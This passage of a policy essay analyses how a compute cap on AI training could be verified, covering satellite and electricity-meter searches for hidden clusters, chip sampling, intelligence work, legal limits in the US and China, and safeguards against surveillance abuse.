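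| 16 H100s (22 kW) | 5 million | Chip sales records, informers | 150,000 | €7 billion | 7 million |

To find 100 MW clusters, searchers could scan free satellite images for new construction and buy one high-resolution image of each candidate site every month. They would buy 24,000 images a year, nearly 14 times as many as the IAEA acquired in 2023. If each image covered 25 square kilometers at $15 per square kilometer, the total would be $9 million a year, though urgent orders could cost ten times as much. Examining the images at an hour each would take about 15 full-time analysts. One government could easily afford this, and Epoch AI already does a smaller version.

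At 10 MW, the same routine would take 120,000 images, $45 million and about 75 analysts. Adding the visits and salaries brings the total to roughly $75 million a year, still less than half of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. But many factories also use 10 MW, so searchers would need utility records and equipment orders too. A foreign or international body can't order a utility to hand these over, so national regulators would have to collect them. In the War on the Rocks reference case for a US–China agreement, national law would require laboratories and cloud providers to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrow reports from them and ask for access when something looked wrong.

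At 1 MW, the data would be easy to process but hard to follow up. Meter readings every 15 minutes from 150,000 customers come to about 5 billion numbers a year, which an ordinary computer can handle. But the 4,500 visits would be more than the IAEA makes. The 3% figure is also optimistic at this size, since a hotel or supermarket can use as much power as the cluster.

A group of 16 H100s uses less than three times as much electricity as the average American commercial customer. A house with a standard 200-amp connection could power it. Just the visits needed to watch every such place would cost nearly 50 times as much as nuclear safeguards, and some of them would be to people's homes.

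The last column of the table covers a related job, making sure that known chips haven't left for a hidden site. Inspectors can do this by checking a random sample. Baker gives a formula for its size:

chips to check = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − missing chips ÷ all chips)

The table assumes 50 million chips worldwide, a 90% chance of detection and one round of checks a year. Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year, and the number of chip checks would exceed that if inspectors had to detect clusters smaller than about 1 MW. Checking once every 100 days would nearly quadruple the annual work. These checks also wouldn't cover chips that were never on the list.

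One round of intelligence collection a year may be too few. The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by estimating how quickly each country could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains that the shortest category is two years or less. The fastest routes to that material get the most frequent and intensive checks. By that standard, any country with enough hidden chips would belong in the shortest category, because a training run can take less than four months.

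### Watching a foreign government

Governments can photograph other countries from orbit without permission. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them. Wasil and colleagues suggest a similar promise of non-interference for AI. If an agreement also banned deliberate concealment, hiding a data center's cooling towers under a roof would itself be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the chips inside were doing.

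Satellites and other unilateral methods can help a state understand the broad shape of a rival's activities, such as its investments in chips and power, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They are of little use for learning what the chips compute, which the paper says requires the inspected state's cooperation. The broad shape is often enough to detect an undeclared cluster, because the site's existence is the violation. It isn't enough if the cluster is inside a chemical plant or a classified government data center. Finding one there from abroad would take intercepted messages or agents, which the target government would treat as espionage.

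It may take an agency years to find someone with access and win their trust, so it would need sources in place before it suspected a particular project. Suppose 60,000 people in a country work on AI, large data centers or their power supply, and 600 of them know about a secret cluster of 100,000 chips. If an agency recruited sources at random from the 60,000, it would need about 230 to have a 90% chance of reaching someone who knew. For a 10,000-chip cluster known to 200 people, it would need about 690. Agencies choose their targets much better than that, but human intelligence also becomes harder as clusters shrink, because fewer people know about them.

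The target can also destroy such a network. In 2017, the New York Times reported that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. China has since made less secret research riskier too. Its revised counter-espionage law, which took effect in July 2023, covers any documents or data that bear on national security, so someone who collected Chinese tenders for an agency looking for AI clusters could plausibly be prosecuted.

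Money is not the main obstacle for the largest powers. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, over a thousand times the estimated cost of the 10 MW search. But few countries have comparable agencies, so most members of a global agreement would have to rely on what those few chose to share. Baker and colleagues list this reliance among the disadvantages of national intelligence, since other countries find shared intelligence hard to verify. An agency that explains how it knows about a cluster may expose its informant. If it doesn't explain, other governments have good reason to hesitate, because intelligence claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion proved wrong.

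### Three inspections or seven

In the test ban talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and thought he was accepting an American proposal, because he believed a US negotiator had said two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. The United States later came down to seven, but Khrushchev refused to go above three.

We can estimate how much the four extra visits would have helped. Suppose Soviet territory produced 40 unexplained tremors in a year, five of which were secret tests. Inspectors choosing at random would have had a 34% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, and a 64% chance with seven. Five tests in a year would have been a serious program, and a 64% chance of exposure might have deterred the Soviet Union from attempting it.

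Soviet leaders saw each extra visit as a chance for American spying. War on the Rocks argues that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical calculations. Negotiators had to weigh that uncertainty against the secrets inspectors might see.

A War on the Rocks article predicts that this conflict will be worse for AI. It cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can also show it where the other is vulnerable. The problem is worst when permitted and forbidden work happen in the same place. Missile silos are easy to recognize from outside and have only one use, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely at a legitimate business. AI clusters fall somewhere in between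 because they are large industrial sites, but the same chips can serve customers, a military program and a forbidden training run.

Inspectors counting chips could learn which sites support national security work, how often hardware fails, and how quickly a country could assemble computing power in a crisis. Even a series of brief compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if an analyst compared them with hiring and electricity use. Stored records may also reveal more in five years, when the other side has better AI to analyze them.

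Baker is more hopeful that secrecy concerns can be overcome. Nearly all countries have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. Disclosing a data center's address seems no worse. The objection from War on the Rocks is stronger for inspections inside the building, which would need ways to check the chips without exposing the models. Those methods are mostly unfinished.

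Searching for undeclared clusters should expose less than monitoring declared ones, because inspectors only have to establish whether AI chips are present. In an ordinary factory, an inspector could walk through with a guide and leave. But classified sites are the hardest to check, because even a short visit may reveal something valuable.

### Mutual surveillance without a treaty

Rivals may do much of this monitoring anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that major powers will monitor each other's most advanced AI projects even without an agreement. They expect that if one power seemed close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by bombing data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy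 with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

The claim about surveillance is convincing for the largest sites, because the 100 MW search is cheap and intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to follow a rival's AI projects. The claim also suggests that the budget for a compute cap wouldn't have to cover all the surveillance, because governments would already be doing some of it.

The claim that this surveillance would deter anyone is weaker. Sabotage works only if a rival discovers the project before it succeeds, so a state that expected an attack would have a stronger motive to hide its chips or spread them over many sites. Without a treaty, states would also have no agreed way to resolve a false alarm. North Korea eventually let American inspectors visit the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. Without such access, an agency that wrongly suspected a chemical plant of housing a cluster would have to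 choose between doing nothing and attacking it.

The declare-and-monitor agreement described in War on the Rocks is a middle option between a strict cap and no agreement. According to the essay, it is plausible if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. A side that thinks being first would give it lasting superiority has little reason to accept even this limited agreement.

### What American law allows against firms

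A government looking for a private company's cluster on its own territory can order utilities, banks and customs officers to hand over records, and it can enter buildings, so it doesn't need spies. Its limits are legal and differ by type of evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal and commercial obstacles out of their analysis but warn that these may stop a search before technical limits do. In the United States, the main restriction is the Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

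Photographing a factory from above is the easiest case. In the late 1970s, Dow Chemical refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its plant in Midland, Michigan, a second time. The agency hired a commercial photographer, who flew over the site with an ordinary mapping camera. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that this was not a search and so had not required a warrant. The majority suggested that using more advanced equipment unavailable to the public, such as satellites, might require one. Anyone can now buy satellite images sharp enough to show cooling fans, so that reservation probably no longer applies to satellite photos of a data center.

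Homes get much more protection. In 1992, federal agents pointed a thermal camera at Danny Kyllo's house, saw that part of it was unusually warm, and suspected that he was growing cannabis under lamps. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled, again by five to four, that they had needed a warrant. The ruling covers devices that the general public doesn't use and that reveal details of a home the police could otherwise learn only by going in. Agents could probably still scan a warehouse for a 1 MW cluster without a warrant, but they would need one to scan a house for 16 H100s, and they would need other evidence to get it.

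Electricity data falls between the two. Naperville, Illinois, runs its own electric utility and installed meters that record each home's consumption every 15 minutes. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court found that collecting this data was a search because it shows what people do at home. It held that the search was reasonable because the city used the data to run the grid and not to prosecute anyone. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave other officials easier access to the data.

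In 2018, a federal appeals court allowed Naperville, Illinois, to record homes' electricity use every 15 minutes, but warned that its conclusion could change if the readings were more frequent or easily accessible to law enforcement. A search for AI clusters could involve both. A law enforcement agency would be using the records, and the method that Kimpson and colleagues developed for recognizing training needs at least two readings a second, 1,800 times as many as Naperville took. The decision binds courts in only three states and concerns homes, so a list of business customers above 10 MW would be much easier to defend in court.

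The government can obtain financial and trade records more easily. The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that customers have no Fourth Amendment right to keep their bank's records from the government, though Congress later added some procedural protection. Importers must declare their goods, and customs officers can open shipments at the border without a warrant. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include customer checks by companies that rent out chips. These checks matter mostly for known data centers, where a violator might rent chips under a false name.

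In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant if a building's owner refuses them entry. They can get one without suspecting a violation, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. An agency enforcing a compute cap could probably get warrants for warehouses and factories the same way, for example by selecting sites at random from all large electricity users.

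Even a modest request for information can fail if an agency skips the required steps. In January 2024, the Energy Information Administration obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of electricity use at 82 cryptocurrency mining companies. An industry group and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in Texas, arguing that there was no emergency. A judge temporarily blocked the survey the day after they filed. About a week later, the agency agreed to abandon it, destroy the answers it had received and consult the public before trying again.

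That dispute concerned procedure, and Congress could avoid a repeat by requiring the reports in the law that sets the compute cap. It still suggests that firms would resist, because the miners objected even though they had less to hide than an illegal AI project would and the agency wanted little more than locations and electricity use. A company that could delay an inspection by four months in court could finish a 100-day run in that time.

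### What Chinese law allows

Chinese investigators face fewer legal barriers. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work, and state-owned companies run almost the entire grid, so a ministry could get a list of unexplained 10 MW customers by asking for it. The 2021 search for cryptocurrency mines worked much like this, but many mines seem to have survived it, so broad powers evidently don't guarantee a thorough search.

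Foreigners seeking data face far more restrictions in China than in the United States, where the law mainly protects firms from their own government. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, companies need government approval before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies. A Chinese utility that gave its customer list to international inspectors without approval might break that law.

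Under a compute cap, China could search its firms easily but would have trouble convincing other countries that it had searched honestly. Searches in the United States would be slower because suspects can challenge them in open court, but the open process would give foreigners more evidence of what the searchers did. An agreement would need to address both problems, for instance by letting inspectors from each side choose some of the sites that the other's regulators visit.

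### Will the search stay limited to large sites?

People who expect surveillance to stay limited point out that large clusters are rare. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to thousands of chips running for months, partly so that verification doesn't intrude on smaller projects. With a threshold of 10 MW, almost all the places to watch would belong to companies, few of them small. Many of these companies already report their emissions, pay customs duties and deal with safety inspectors, so another question about an electricity connection would hardly change their relationship with the government.

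The opposing argument is that the search can't stay limited to large sites. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to split training among many data centers with little loss, so an agreement would have to cover small sites too. Training also keeps getting more efficient, so the compute cap would have to keep falling to prevent the same result. In the table, lowering the minimum site size from 10 MW to 1 MW multiplies the number of places to search by 15. Lowering it further to 16 H100s multiplies that number by another 33 and brings in private homes.

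For about a decade, Sacramento's public utility searched its customers' electricity records for unusually high use, to find cannabis being grown in homes, and passed names to the police. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which helped bring a lawsuit, the utility sent more than 33,000 tips, and the monthly use it considered suspicious fell from 7,000 kilowatt-hours in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. In November 2025, a California court ruled that the program violated a state privacy law, because the police had asked for whole areas' records without evidence of a particular crime.

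A group of 16 H100s uses about 16,000 kilowatt-hours a month, so it would stand out even more than most cannabis growers. But the same data would flag people with heated pools, several electric cars or medical equipment. Sacramento's threshold for investigating homes fell to 2,800 kilowatt-hours, lower than anyone had planned at the start, because growers used less power. A search for AI clusters would face the same pressure to lower its threshold.

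The optimists seem right about cluster caps of 10 MW or higher, and the pessimists seem right about MIRI's limit. A government that wanted a very low cap without watching homes would have to rely mostly on tracking new chips and accept that it would miss many small groups of older ones.

### Would safeguards prevent abuse?

The usual proposals are to limit how officials can use the data, have an independent body oversee them, and let the powers expire unless lawmakers renew them. The United States tried all of these after the attacks of September 2001. Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records for terrorism and foreign intelligence cases, with a court's approval. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it. From 2006, the court secretly approved the collection of millions of Americans' phone records, on the theory that all the records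 might be relevant to some investigation.

A leak revealed the program to the public in 2013. In January 2014, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. All three safeguards were formally in place during those years, but the court heard only the government's side, and most members of Congress knew little about how officials interpreted the law.

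International inspectors can misuse access too. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN inspection team in Iraq to install equipment that intercepted Iraqi military communications. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it let no UN weapons inspectors back in until November 2002. Because many of the inspectors had been on loan from governments, the UN staffed the replacement team with its own employees. A monitoring body for AI would be wise to do the same from the start, because one proven case of spying could end inspections for everyone.

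A promise to use data only for the compute cap is weak if officials hold all the data. A War on the Rocks article proposes a stricter standard called filterability. Under this standard, evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

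Filtering domestic records should be easier. A utility could search its own meter readings and report only business customers whose use stays above 1 MW day and night, so the government would never hold anyone else's readings. Writing that threshold into law would stop officials from quietly lowering it, as they did in Sacramento. The monitoring body could also publish each year how many records it searched, how many sites it visited and how many clusters it found. If it kept finding none, though, the public couldn't tell whether there were none to find or the search was too weak.

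Expiry dates work better for domestic search powers than for treaty inspections. Lawmakers can restore a lapsed domestic power within weeks if they want to. If inspections under an agreement end on a known date, a violator can prepare and start a training run the next day. Most of the extra checks in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were to end after 10 to 25 years, as Baker notes, which at least gave other countries time to plan. For a compute cap, letting the stored data expire while keeping the right to inspect would probably be safer. Deleting meter readings and images of cleared sites after two or three years would reduce what a future government could learn from them. But it would also destroy some of the old records that searchers need to find clusters built long before anyone suspected them.
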